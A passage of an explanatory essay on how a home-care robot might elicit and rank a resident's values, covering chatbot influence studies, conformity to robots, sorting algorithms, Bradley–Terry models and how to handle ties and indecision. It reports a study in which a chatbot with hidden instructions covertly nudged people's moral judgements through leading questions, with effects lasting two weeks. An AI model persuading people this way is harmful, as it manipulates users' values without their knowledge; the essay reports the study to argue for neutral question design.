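Longer conversations can temporarily change which values people put first. In each of three rounds of the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants read a new dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and completed a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing, for at least five messages and at most ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The chatbots had instructions to act as "thinking partners", without recommending an action or promoting any value.

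The main measure was the importance people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the importance they gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others. Each questionnaire item used a scale from 1 to 6. Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who chatted moved towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are small to medium effects (d = 0.37 to 0.51), but all three groups had, on average, rated social values slightly higher at the start and rated personal values higher afterwards. By the third round, which involved no AI, the differences from the fixed-text group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08.

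The chatbots' messages may not have caused this change. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and Rahman and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time to think. For a robot's designer, the cause matters less than the timing. A change that fades within half an hour could stay in the robot's records for months if the robot saves the resident's ranking during that time.

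The conversations also affected people's wording. Their advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages from another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. If the robot talks about "dignity" before asking the resident for her reasons, and she then mentions dignity, she may be repeating the robot's word.

### When robots disagree

A robot that openly disagrees with someone is more forceful than one that just chats, even if it doesn't try to win the argument. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), people talked with Immanuel, a robot that can defend several ethical views, about whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. Immanuel first said it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever view the person held, and finally asked for a justification.

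People who leaned towards utilitarian judgements began the conversation more certain of their view than people who leaned towards deontological ones, but by the end this difference had disappeared. At least one group's certainty must have changed, but the conversation combined doubt, disagreement and a request for reasons, so it is unclear which of these caused the change. Lindner and colleagues were studying how people would accept the robot, not trying to change their minds, and people can become more or less certain without changing their verdict. Still, if a home-care robot needs to find out how sure the resident is, it should ask before commenting on her answer.

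Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, measured how often disagreement changes a person's answer. Seventeen students and researchers sat between two Furhats, robotic heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, they chose which of two words better described a set of images about human values. Each robot then announced its own choice without giving an argument, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

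Participants changed 22.73 per cent of their answers (15 of 66) when both robots disagreed with them, about 2 per cent (4 of 204) when only one did, and none when neither did. When only one robot disagreed, it made no significant difference whether that robot was the one the researchers had programmed to seem more aware of human values. Participants also took longer to give their final answer when both robots disagreed than when only one did.

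The participants were labelling pictures, not ranking moral values, and Pusceddu and colleagues had deliberately chosen pictures that both words fitted about equally well. People may hold views about their own safety or privacy more firmly. Close calls are common when someone ranks her values, though, and a little pressure can decide them. The low figure for a single dissenter is reassuring for a house with one robot. But a resident may be outnumbered if her daughter is in the room and agrees with the robot, so it would be sensible to question the resident in private.

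### When a chatbot sets out to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the only one of these experiments to test deliberate persuasion. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

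Forty-seven people rated the acts again about two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judgement | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle without any persuasion, which is also the direction the chatbot was pushing them. To check whether this explained the lower ratings, Teng and colleagues looked separately at high ratings of acts that the chatbot had not discussed. These ratings did not fall significantly straight after the neutral chat, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. They did fall over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take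 this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two conditions narrowed, so the drop from 7.48 to 6.81 probably overstates the lasting effect.

The two experiments measured different things, so they do not show that persuasion has lasting effects and ordinary conversation does not. Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts again and, despite the paper's title, did not measure which values people put first. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after people had moved on to a new dilemma. Someone might remember an argument about the manager and his relative for two weeks without reordering their values.

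The persuasive chatbot had instructions to ask people for their reasons and to bring up considerations on one side "through questions and comparisons", without revealing its aim. People rated it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they did not notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Questions clearly can persuade, though. If the resident chooses honesty and the robot replies, "And what if you slipped with nobody around?", it is using the same technique, whether or not its designer intended that.

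### Rules for the robot

None of these experiments had a robot work out how someone ranks their values, so the following rules are inferences from them:

- Give no verdicts. The robot should not praise an answer, object to it or mention what other people choose. If the resident asks what it would do, it can reply that it wants to go by her view and will not suggest an answer.
- Acknowledge every answer in the same way. "Thank you, I've noted that" works for any choice. If the robot responds to some answers with "Good" and to others with "I see", she will soon learn which ones it seems to prefer.
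- Ask for reasons only after recording the choice. The robot should ask after every choice and in the same words, such as "What mattered most to you there?" If it asks only when an answer is surprising, the question becomes a challenge.
- Follow a fixed script. A language model can help to recognise which option she means when she answers in her own words. It should not make up dilemmas, explanations or follow-up questions during the session.

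The last rule is needed because instructing the model to be neutral may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues gave three models that instruction, and people's priorities still shifted. A fixed script can be biased too, as the hairdresser draft was, but the designer can read it in advance, ask others to look for bias and correct it. The script should also include answers to factual questions she is likely to ask, such as how slippery the steps are, so the robot doesn't have to improvise.

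The robot should also choose when to ask. If the person has just told it about a friend's fall, safety will be on her mind, and the robot can ask another day.

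## How many questions to ask, in what order, and how answers become a ranking

The robot could ask the resident about every pair of values, or ask about some pairs and infer the rest. A set of n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 10 pairs for her five values and 45 for ten. The inference relies on transitivity, which means that if she puts safety above autonomy and autonomy above privacy, the robot can conclude without asking that she puts safety above privacy. A procedure that ranks things this way is called a sort.

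### Sorting by binary insertion

Binary insertion builds the ranking one value at a time. To place a new value, the robot compares it with the middle one of the values already ranked, then with the middle one of those that remain possible neighbours, until only one position is left. If there are two middle values, either will do. With the ten answers listed earlier, it could go like this:

1. The robot asks about safety and autonomy. She puts safety first, so the ranking is S, A.
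2. It compares honesty with autonomy. She puts autonomy first, so honesty goes last: S, A, H.
3. It compares privacy with autonomy and then with honesty. Privacy loses both times: S, A, H, P.
4. It compares fairness with honesty and then with privacy. Fairness loses both times: S, A, H, P, F.

That took six questions, but other answers could have taken eight (1 + 2 + 2 + 3). According to *QuickXsort* (2018), inserting an item among k − 1 sorted items takes log₂ k comparisons, rounded up, or one fewer for some positions. If all orders of the five values were equally likely, the average would be about 7.1 questions.

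No sorting method can guarantee a full ranking of five values in fewer than seven questions. Five values have 5! = 120 possible orders. Each question has two possible answers, so six questions can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, while seven can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128. *Improved Average Complexity for Comparison-Based Sorting* (2017) counts orders in the same way.

Merge insertion ranks five values in seven questions. The robot asks about two separate pairs and then about the two winners. This gives a chain of three ranked values, plus a fourth value known only to rank below the top one. Two more questions place the fifth value in the chain. The last two place the fourth value among those below the value it lost to, of which there are at most three. The method saves questions because, as *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion* (2019) explains, it inserts items into lists of 2ᵏ − 1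 where it can, and each of these insertions takes exactly k comparisons. Inserting into a list of four can take three comparisons, as many as inserting into a list of seven.

| Values | Every pair | Binary insertion, at most | Minimum any sort can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 22 |

Binary insertion is simpler to program than merge insertion and nearly as good. By the figures in *Improved Average Complexity for Comparison-Based Sorting*, it averages only about 0.02 more comparisons per item on long lists. Sorting saves the resident two to four questions, but it would save someone with ten values at least twenty.

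### Why a sort cannot find a cycle

With an efficient sort, the robot never asks a question whose answer is already implied by earlier answers, so the answers cannot contradict each other. Even someone who tossed a coin for every answer would end up with a consistent ranking.

The resident's answers about safety, autonomy and honesty form a cycle, so whichever two the robot hears first, it infers the third incorrectly.

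| First answer | Second answer | Ranking | What the robot infers | What she would have answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S above A | A above H | S, A, H | S above H | H above S |
| H above S | S above A | H, S, A | H above A | A above H |
| A above H | H above S | A, H, S | A above S | S above A |

None of the three runs shows any sign of a problem, but her "highest value" could be safety, honesty or autonomy, depending on which pairs the designer put first.

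A sort can also hide a mistaken answer. Suppose another resident ranks the values S, A, H, P, F, but misunderstands one story and puts privacy above autonomy. In step 3, the robot would then compare privacy with safety and never with honesty, so privacy would end up second instead of fourth. If the robot had asked about all ten pairs, the same mistake would have left autonomy, honesty and privacy with two wins each. This tie would show that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one.

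### Adding check questions

After the sort, the robot should therefore ask two more questions whose answers the ranking already implies. The sort will already have compared each pair of neighbouring values directly, because no other answers can settle their order, so these two questions will compare values further apart in the ranking.

One check should compare two values that are two places apart in the ranking, if the robot has not already asked about every such pair. These values are likely to be closer in importance than values further apart, which makes a contradiction more likely. If the robot continues any of the three runs above by binary insertion, the only such pair it will not have asked about is the missing comparison among safety, autonomy and honesty, so asking about it exposes the cycle. The other check should compare the top value with the bottom one, because a contradiction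 there would damage the ranking most.

If either answer contradicts the ranking, the robot should ask about all the remaining pairs. Two checks can still miss a contradiction. For example, if the resident's only odd answer had been to put privacy above safety, the first run would have passed both checks.

With five values, the sort and the checks take eight to ten questions, so a patient resident might as well compare all ten pairs. The plan is more useful for longer lists. With ten values, the sort and eight checks would take at most 33 questions, while comparing every pair would take 45.

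The early questions also need care, because a sort builds on their answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues) reviews evidence that people's first few choices in an unfamiliar setting can be unstable because they are still forming their preferences. It suggests disregarding some initial answers if a designer expects this instability. The robot could begin with two practice dilemmas that do not count, then choose the starting pair at random so that no value always benefits from coming first.

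### Counting wins

If the robot has asked about every pair, the simplest way to turn answers into numbers is a *win count*, the number of comparisons that a value has won. The resident's counts are 3 for safety, 3 for autonomy, 3 for honesty, 1 for privacy and 0 for fairness. Five values in a consistent order would have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the three equal counts are a sign of her cycle. (There are also measures of how far a whole set of answers departs from a consistent order.)

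Win counts are misleading after a sort. In the six-question example, safety ranked first but won only one comparison, because the robot asked about it only once, while autonomy and honesty won two each. Win counts are comparable only if the robot has asked about every pair of values equally often.

The win counts also don't show how strongly she prefers one value to another. Privacy has one more win than fairness because she once preferred it in a story, but she might have found that choice easy or very hard.

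### The Bradley–Terry model

When the robot has several answers for each pair, from different stories, it can use the proportion of times that each value wins. The Bradley–Terry model gives each value i a positive number wᵢ, here called its strength, and predicts how likely it is to win a comparison with value j:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Suppose the robot presents four stories about safety and autonomy, and someone chooses safety in three. The model fits these answers if safety has strength 3 and autonomy has strength 1, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the same person chooses autonomy over privacy in two stories out of three, privacy has strength 0.5. The model predicts that this person would choose safety over privacy about 86 per cent of the time (3 / 3.5), although the robot never asked about that pair. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30, 10 and 5 would give the same predictions.

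With more pairs, usually no set of strengths matches every proportion, so the robot uses the strengths that make all the answers together most probable.

These strengths describe how often a person is expected to choose one value over another, so they can't serve as weights for comparing gains and losses. A ratio of 3 to 1 for safety over autonomy means that the person is expected to choose safety in three out of four such stories, not that one unit of safety is worth three units of autonomy. If someone cares only slightly more about safety but always chooses it, the fitted ratio would grow without limit. A person who cares far more about safety but is easily distracted could have a ratio of only 3 to 1.

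To estimate weights, the robot has to vary the stakes and record them. A common approach, which Keswani and colleagues use in most of their simulations, is to score each option as a weighted sum of its features and assume that the person picks the option with the higher score. The assumption of fixed weights can fail too. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that the importance of one feature can depend on another, so that no fixed set of weights adds up to the right judgement.

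The model also handles the resident's cycle badly. The best fit to her ten answers gives safety, autonomy and honesty equal strength, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice whenever two of them conflict. That would describe her poorly if she gave the same three answers every time, but the model treats the pattern as noise because no set of strengths can produce a cycle. Extensions that allow for ties don't fix this, because in a cycle of firm answers she has a definite preference within each pair.

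The model also assumes that a person can judge each case separately, as Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. This is doubtful for fairness between residents, because whether it is fair for the robot to help the resident first tonight depends on whom it helped first yesterday. Flanigan and Si show that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from answers about single cases, however many the person gives. Fairness lost all four of the resident's comparisons, perhaps partly because each covered only a single evening. It would be better to ask her to choose between two ways the robot could divide its time over a week.

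### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

The robot can also ask fewer questions by using the answers so far to choose the next one, which is called active learning. Keswani and colleagues tested two versions in simulations. One asks the question whose answer is least certain under the fitted model. With the strengths above, that is autonomy against privacy (67 to 33), rather than safety against autonomy (75 to 25) or safety against privacy (86 to 14).

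In the Bayesian version, the robot keeps a range of models that fit the answers so far and asks the question on which their predictions differ most. This avoids wasting questions on a pair that someone has already compared twenty times, choosing each option ten times. The next answer is hard to predict, but all the plausible models give about even odds, so the robot would learn little from it.

Both versions learned faster than random questions when the simulated person's preferences were stable. Keswani and colleagues then tried several complications, with 50 simulated people for each setting:

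- **Changed preferences.** Some simulated people switched to completely new weights partway through. When each option had five features, the Bayesian version overtook random questions again within 20 questions, on average. With ten features, both versions did about as well as random questions or worse, because they had chosen their questions using answers that were now out of date.
- **Unsteady answers.** If people had fixed weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer when options were close, the Bayesian version still did better than random questions. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, almost all of the advantage disappeared.
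- **The wrong model.** Some simulated people used if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50, while the program assumed a weighted sum. With few features, active learning then did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.

A home-care robot that asks about five values is closer to the favourable five-feature case, but the simulations don't account for how hard the questions are to answer. Active learning tends to select *close calls*, comparisons in which the two options matter almost equally to the person, and answers to these are also the least reliable. In a kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues, cited by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on certain repeated comparisons, and seemed to vary more on those they found difficult.

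Hard choices can be unpleasant as well. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who had each talked through three kidney-allocation choices. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A robot that always asked the most informative question could give the resident one hard choice after another, and her answers might become even less reliable as she tired.

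The robot should therefore mix close calls with easier questions and limit the total. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person plausible, and many tens or hundreds burdensome. Sorting the resident's values and running the checks takes at most ten questions. Adding two more stories for each of the four neighbouring pairs in her ranking would bring the total to at most 18, which the robot could spread over several days. With so few values, the robot hardly needs active learning, except to choose which pair gets another story.

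### Forced choices and graded answers

Letting the resident say "I can't choose" is the smallest step towards a graded answer, and it might save many questions. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with five weights each and measured the total error in the estimated weights (the true weights add up to 1, and the largest possible error is 2). When moderately indecisive people could say they were indifferent or torn, the error fell below 0.05 after roughly 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for people who were never undecided. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34.

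An undecided answer rules out many possible weights because it shows that the two options are nearly balanced or pull strongly in opposite directions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "I can't choose" to avoid the effort of deciding. Undecided answers may also help less if the robot does not choose its questions adaptively.

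In a fuller graded answer, she would say how much of one value she would give up for another. For decades, economists have used gambles to compare the two approaches. In a choice task, people pick between, for example, a certain $14 and a 50% chance of $30. In a valuation task, they state the certain amount they would value as much as the gamble. Some economists regard choices as the better measure. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, reanalysed 424 experiments in which the same people did both tasks, and found that choices were roughly twice as variable as valuations.

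If people use the same underlying preferences in both tasks, this means that valuations are more precise. But they may not, because in the same analysis the average preferences implied by choices and valuations differed significantly in about 80 per cent of the 84 groups of experiments, though neither was more cautious overall. Some of the extra variation in choices could therefore reflect real differences between people rather than noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues also warn that the framing of a question can bias both methods, and they recommend collecting both kinds of answer.

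Their paper also helps to interpret disagreements between choices and valuations. The usual test, which compares only the overall proportions of people who preferred the safer option, found significant differences between the two tasks in 55 per cent of these experiments. After they allowed for different amounts of noise in each task, only 12 per cent were clearly incompatible with stable preferences. So if a resident chooses safety in a story but gives a graded answer that slightly favours autonomy, the robot should not assume that she has changed her mind.

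Honesty and safety have no common scale, as gambles do with money, but the robot can get a similar answer by raising the stakes in steps. In the frosty-steps dilemma, it could ask whether she would want it to lie to the caretaker to prevent a likely bruise, then a sprained wrist, then a broken hip. From the injury at which her answer changes, the robot can estimate how much safety it takes to outweigh that lie, which it couldn't do from a single choice.

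Asking the graded version for all ten pairs would be tedious, and seeing a list of worsening injuries might make her more likely to choose safety. It makes sense to record her ordinary choices first and use the graded version only for values next to each other in her ranking, where a small change in the stakes is most likely to change what the robot should do. If she rejects the lie even to prevent a broken hip, she may be giving honesty strict priority, or she may accept a lie only to prevent something worse than any injury on the list.

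## What a tie can mean and which question to ask next

However the robot chooses its questions, it may find a *tie*, where the person's answers so far don't rank either of two values above the other. A tie does no harm until the two values conflict. Then the robot has to act, but it can't use the ranking to choose between them.

Suppose safety and autonomy are tied when the resident gets up to walk to the kitchen. The robot must either walk beside her or stay where it is. If its program picks whichever value is listed first, it may walk beside her every evening. If the program does nothing without a clear instruction, the robot will always stay put. Either way, it acts as if it ranked one value above the other, although she never gave it that ranking and the programmer may not have noticed choosing one.

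### Five reasons for a tie

The best follow-up question depends on why the values are tied. In *indifference*, the person finds the two options equally good. In an *inner conflict*, the person has strong reasons for each option and cannot decide between them. Either can lead someone to say "I can't choose". Values can also tie for three other reasons.

| Source of the tie | What the robot has on record | What to ask next |
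|---|---|---|
| The pair never came up | No answer, and no chain of answers that implies one | The dilemma for that pair |
| Indifference | "I can't choose" | "Does it matter to you which one the robot does?" |
| A close call blurred by noise | Answers that split between the two values | One or two more stories, then a version with different stakes |
| Inner conflict | "I can't choose", even after a slight improvement to one option | "What should the robot do if this happens and you still can't choose?" |
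| A cycle | Firm answers that run in a circle | The dilemmas in the circle again, in new stories |

The first kind of tie is easy to overlook when a session ends early. If the robot has asked only about safety against autonomy and honesty against privacy, safety and honesty may have one win each, but the person hasn't compared them with each other.

Asking about the same two values over and over is a poor way to settle a close call. Suppose someone would choose privacy over fairness in 60 per cent of stories. The robot would need about 190 stories to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this from an even split at the usual 5 per cent significance level. After a handful of split answers, it should treat the values as nearly equal and find out which stakes change the person's choice.

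### Equal win counts after forced answers

If the robot has asked about every pair and the person had to choose each time, a tie in win counts always means the answers contain a cycle like the resident's.

To see why, suppose two values, X and Y, have the same number of wins and X beat Y. One of X's wins was against Y, so Y has one more win than X against the remaining values. Y therefore beat some value Z that X did not beat. Since the person had to choose between X and Z, Z beat X. So X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X.

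In the resident's ten answers, safety, autonomy and honesty have three wins each. Safety and autonomy both beat privacy and fairness. Autonomy lost to safety but has as many wins because it also beat honesty, which safety did not. Her answers therefore form a cycle, with safety above autonomy, autonomy above honesty, and honesty above safety.

The reverse is also true. If all five win counts differ, the answers contain no cycle. The counts must be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the value with four wins beat all the others, the value with three beat all but the top one, and so on down.

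Equal win counts reveal a contradiction only if the robot asked about every pair and the resident had to choose each time. If the robot used a sorting method, equal counts may mean only that it skipped some pairs. If the resident was allowed to answer "I can't choose", privacy and fairness can draw with each other and lose to every other value. Both then have no wins, even though the answers are consistent.

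Forcing every answer also hides indifference. Someone who finds three values equally important and picks at random each time can answer the three pairs in eight ways, two of which are cycles. So the robot has a one in four chance of recording a contradiction even though the person is indifferent, and otherwise it records a ranking the person doesn't hold.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose that the resident had not put privacy above fairness in her tenth answer, but had said that she could not choose. The dilemma was:

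> Next week the robot has some spare hours to share among the residents, and those who sleep badly need more of them. A corridor sensor records who gets up at night. Reading the records would affect only your privacy, and you get the same number of hours either way. If the robot reads them, it learns when you were up, and a neighbour who sleeps badly gets the extra hour she needs. If it does not, it learns nothing about your nights, and she goes without that hour.

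The robot can use an argument from philosophers who study incomparability as a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the two careers are not equally good. Ronald de Sousa discussed a version of the argument about preferences in 1974, and Ruth Chang later named it the small-improvement argument. *Hard Cases of Comparison* (Messerli and Reuter, 2017) reports that most philosophers accept that such hard cases differ from cases of equal goodness.

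The robot can apply the test in three steps:

1. It makes one option slightly better. If it reads the records, it will now delete them the same evening instead of keeping them for a week.
2. It checks that the change is an improvement in her eyes, by asking which she would prefer if it were going to read the records anyway.
3. It repeats the original question with the improved option.

Someone who finds two options equally good should choose one of them if it is improved. So if she now wants the robot to read the records, she was indifferent or close to it, and if she still cannot choose, she was not indifferent.

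The second step is needed because people do not always act on a slight improvement. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In some pairs, the only difference was that one patient had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could answer "flip a coin" did so. If the resident similarly has no preference between deleting the records tonight and deleting them next week, her second "I can't choose" does not show what the first one meant.

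The improvement also has to be small, because a large one would settle the choice even for someone who is badly torn. Even a small improvement can mislead if she slightly preferred privacy without noticing, because faster deletion might then only make the two options equal. The robot can check for this by improving the privacy option instead, for example by letting the neighbour have half of her hour. If she had a slight preference for privacy, she would now choose that option. The robot has good evidence that her difficulty is more than a close call only if she cannot choose in either version.

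### If she is only unsure

An obvious objection is that one option may be better by her own values, but she doesn't know enough to tell which, and a slight improvement is too small to settle her doubts. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang calls people who explain all hard cases this way epistemicists. Others think that the options are incomparable, or that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and hard cases are borderline cases. In a later paper, Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness.

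Even if all of this is true, the robot can still use the test to rule out indifference, which is all it needs the test to do. Someone confident that two options are equally good would choose whichever one was improved, and the resident did not. To find out whether she lacks information, the robot can use answers from its fixed script to tell her who would see the records and how much her neighbour would miss the hour, then ask again another day. If the facts let her choose, she was unsure. If she still cannot choose, she may be torn, or she may be unsure how much the two values matter to her. The robot probably cannot tell which, but in either case she has not told it to put one value first.

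Chang's own explanation is that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem exactly equal, but it would be odd to say that we cannot compare them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument that we can. It uses an imaginary series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. A small step along a single dimension should not make two people impossible to compare, so we can compare Mozart with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics have objected to the argument, and some philosophers think vagueness explains the same cases more simply.

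A programmer might store each value as a range of weights, say 2 to 4 for privacy and 2.5 to 3.5 for fairness, and treat overlapping ranges as a tie. This matches the pattern in the test, since the ranges still overlap after one is raised slightly. *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that such intervals cannot represent parity, but they are still a reasonable way to record the robot's uncertainty about her weights.

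### Allowing for ties in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from a strength for each value, has no place for "I can't choose". The statistician Roger Davidson extended it in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments* (1970). His version adds one number, ν (nu), for how readily the person declares a tie:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ + ν√(wᵢwⱼ))

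P(tie) = ν√(wᵢwⱼ) / (wᵢ + wⱼ + ν√(wᵢwⱼ))

If ν is 0, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. If ν is 1 and two values have equal strength, each of the three answers has a probability of one third. If ν is 1 and the strengths are 3 and 1, the stronger value wins 52 per cent of the time, the weaker wins 17 per cent, and 30 per cent of the answers are ties. The robot can estimate ν from her answers. If she cannot choose in half of the stories about two equally strong values, ν is 2.

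Ties are most likely when the two values have equal strengths, so the model treats every "I can't choose" as a sign that the values are close. It does not distinguish between someone who is torn and someone who is indifferent. When ties are left out, the two values still win in the ratio of their strengths, which is 3 to 1 in this example. A robot that fits the same strengths to forced and unforced answers therefore assumes that letting people abstain removes the same fraction of votes from each value.

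The kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. In their first study, 60 people had to choose between two patients in each of 15 questions, and 62 others could also answer "flip a coin", which they did about 30 per cent of the time. For each question, McElfresh and colleagues identified the patient with more votes.

| How to count the votes | Share for the more popular patient |
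|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 83% |
| Coin option allowed, coin answers left out | 89% |
| Coin option allowed, each coin answer split half and half | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin answers reproduces the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many of these people seem to have had a leaning that they preferred not to act on. The test of the difference treated each person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 different people, so the evidence is weaker than its p-value (below 0.01) suggests.

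In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out when individuals choose the coin by fitting several models to the answers of 106 people who had chosen it at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people toss the coin when the patients are nearly equal. For 22, it was a model in which they toss it when both patients have a strong claim. For another 30, it was a neural network, which doesn't explain why they chose the coin. The sorting is rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, but it suggests that "I can't choose" doesn't mean the same thing for everybody.

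The robot also shouldn't rely on a language model to guess where she will hesitate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that the models it tested rarely expressed indecision about kidney dilemmas under any definition the researchers used, while people expressed it much more often.

### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference by adding up the weighted support for each option separately. The sum of the two amounts measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference between them measures how clear the choice is. A person is indifferent if the sum is below a threshold, as in their example of a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person is in conflict if the sum is high enough but the difference is less than a set fraction of it, as when the trolley will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

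Here is how the model would classify three people who answer the question about the sensor records, with the threshold and the fraction both at 0.25:

| Support for reading | Support for not reading | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Indifferent (total below 0.25) |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | In conflict (difference below 0.19) |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Chooses reading (difference above 0.18) |

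This notion of indifference differs from the one behind the small-improvement test. Adding 0.05 to the support for reading leaves the first person indifferent and the second in conflict, so the test would not tell them apart, but asking whether the choice matters to them would. The test is better for someone who cares a good deal about both options and finds them exactly balanced, which the model counts as conflict. The robot should therefore first ask whether the choice matters, and use the test only if the answer is yes.

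Flanigan and Si tested the effect of forced answers by simulating people who were sometimes undecided, while the program assumed that they always had a preference. When undecided, some chose at random, some followed their most important value that favoured one side, and some chose the option most like themselves. The error in the estimated weights was 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Most decisions based on those weights were still good, with an average loss of 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the gap between the best and worst available choices. In the worst case, the loss was 17 to 39 per cent of the largest such gap.

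The people who fell back on their top value are the most relevant to a care robot. The program overestimated that value's weight in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 0.13 on weights that sum to 1. A resident who answers "safety" whenever she is stuck could end up with a robot that is more cautious than she wants.

Letting people report indecision avoided this. It also explains the reduction in questions described earlier, which was at least three quarters for moderately indecisive people but disappeared when people were undecided about nearly everything. Also reporting which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so one button marked "I can't choose" is enough for estimating weights. The robot still needs the follow-up question because a default is harmless if she does not mind but may be quite wrong if she is torn.

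### Whether to break the tie

The robot can leave some ties unresolved. If privacy and fairness seldom conflict in this house, it gains little by pressing her to rank them. More questions make sense if the two values never came up together, if she lacked facts, or if her answers were split. If she is torn, more questions are more likely to wear her down than to settle the tie, and an answer she gives just to end the questioning is a forced one.

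It is often better to ask her when the situation arises, because the stakes are then definite and she has to judge only one case. The robot should record her answer as a decision about that case, since one evening's choice does not settle the order of two values. Asking then works for the sensor records, which can wait until after breakfast, but not if she is dizzy and already on her feet, if she is asleep, or if a visitor would overhear a question about her nights. Asking each time would also become a nuisance if the same tie came up several times a day.

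For those cases the robot needs a fixed rule, preferably one that she has chosen. One plausible rule is to take whichever action is easier to undo. If the robot leaves the records closed today, it can still read them tomorrow, but it cannot restore her privacy once it has read them. Over time, though, this rule would favour privacy over many other values, so it amounts to a ranking. The robot should tell her so and ask: "If you can't choose, the robot will leave the records closed. Is that all right?" She may well be able to answer this even though she could not answer the dilemma.

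A coin toss favours neither value in the long run. Messerli and Reuter note that tossing a coin seems reasonable when two options are equally good, but people in the kidney study often chose it when the patients were clearly unequal. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some of them wanted to be fair and others wanted to avoid a difficult decision or the responsibility for it. A resident who is torn might welcome a coin toss for either reason. She might also be appalled to learn that her robot had tossed a coin to decide a question about her privacy, so the robot should do this only with her agreement.

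Repeated tosses can also lead to an exchange that the resident would have refused outright, a risk that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes with Raz's two careers. Suppose the robot starts by leaving the records closed, and the neighbour loses one hour as a result. The next week it could read them, but would have to keep them for a month. The resident cannot choose, and the coin comes up for reading. A week later the robot could close the records again, but the neighbour would now lose two hours. The resident again cannot choose, and the coin comes up for closing. The records are closed, as they were at the start, but the neighbour is an hour worse off. The philosopher John Broome answers that choosing one option over another also commits you to refusing worse versions of the one you rejected, unless you disown the earlier choice. So the robot should toss once, record the result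 and keep to it until the resident changes her mind.

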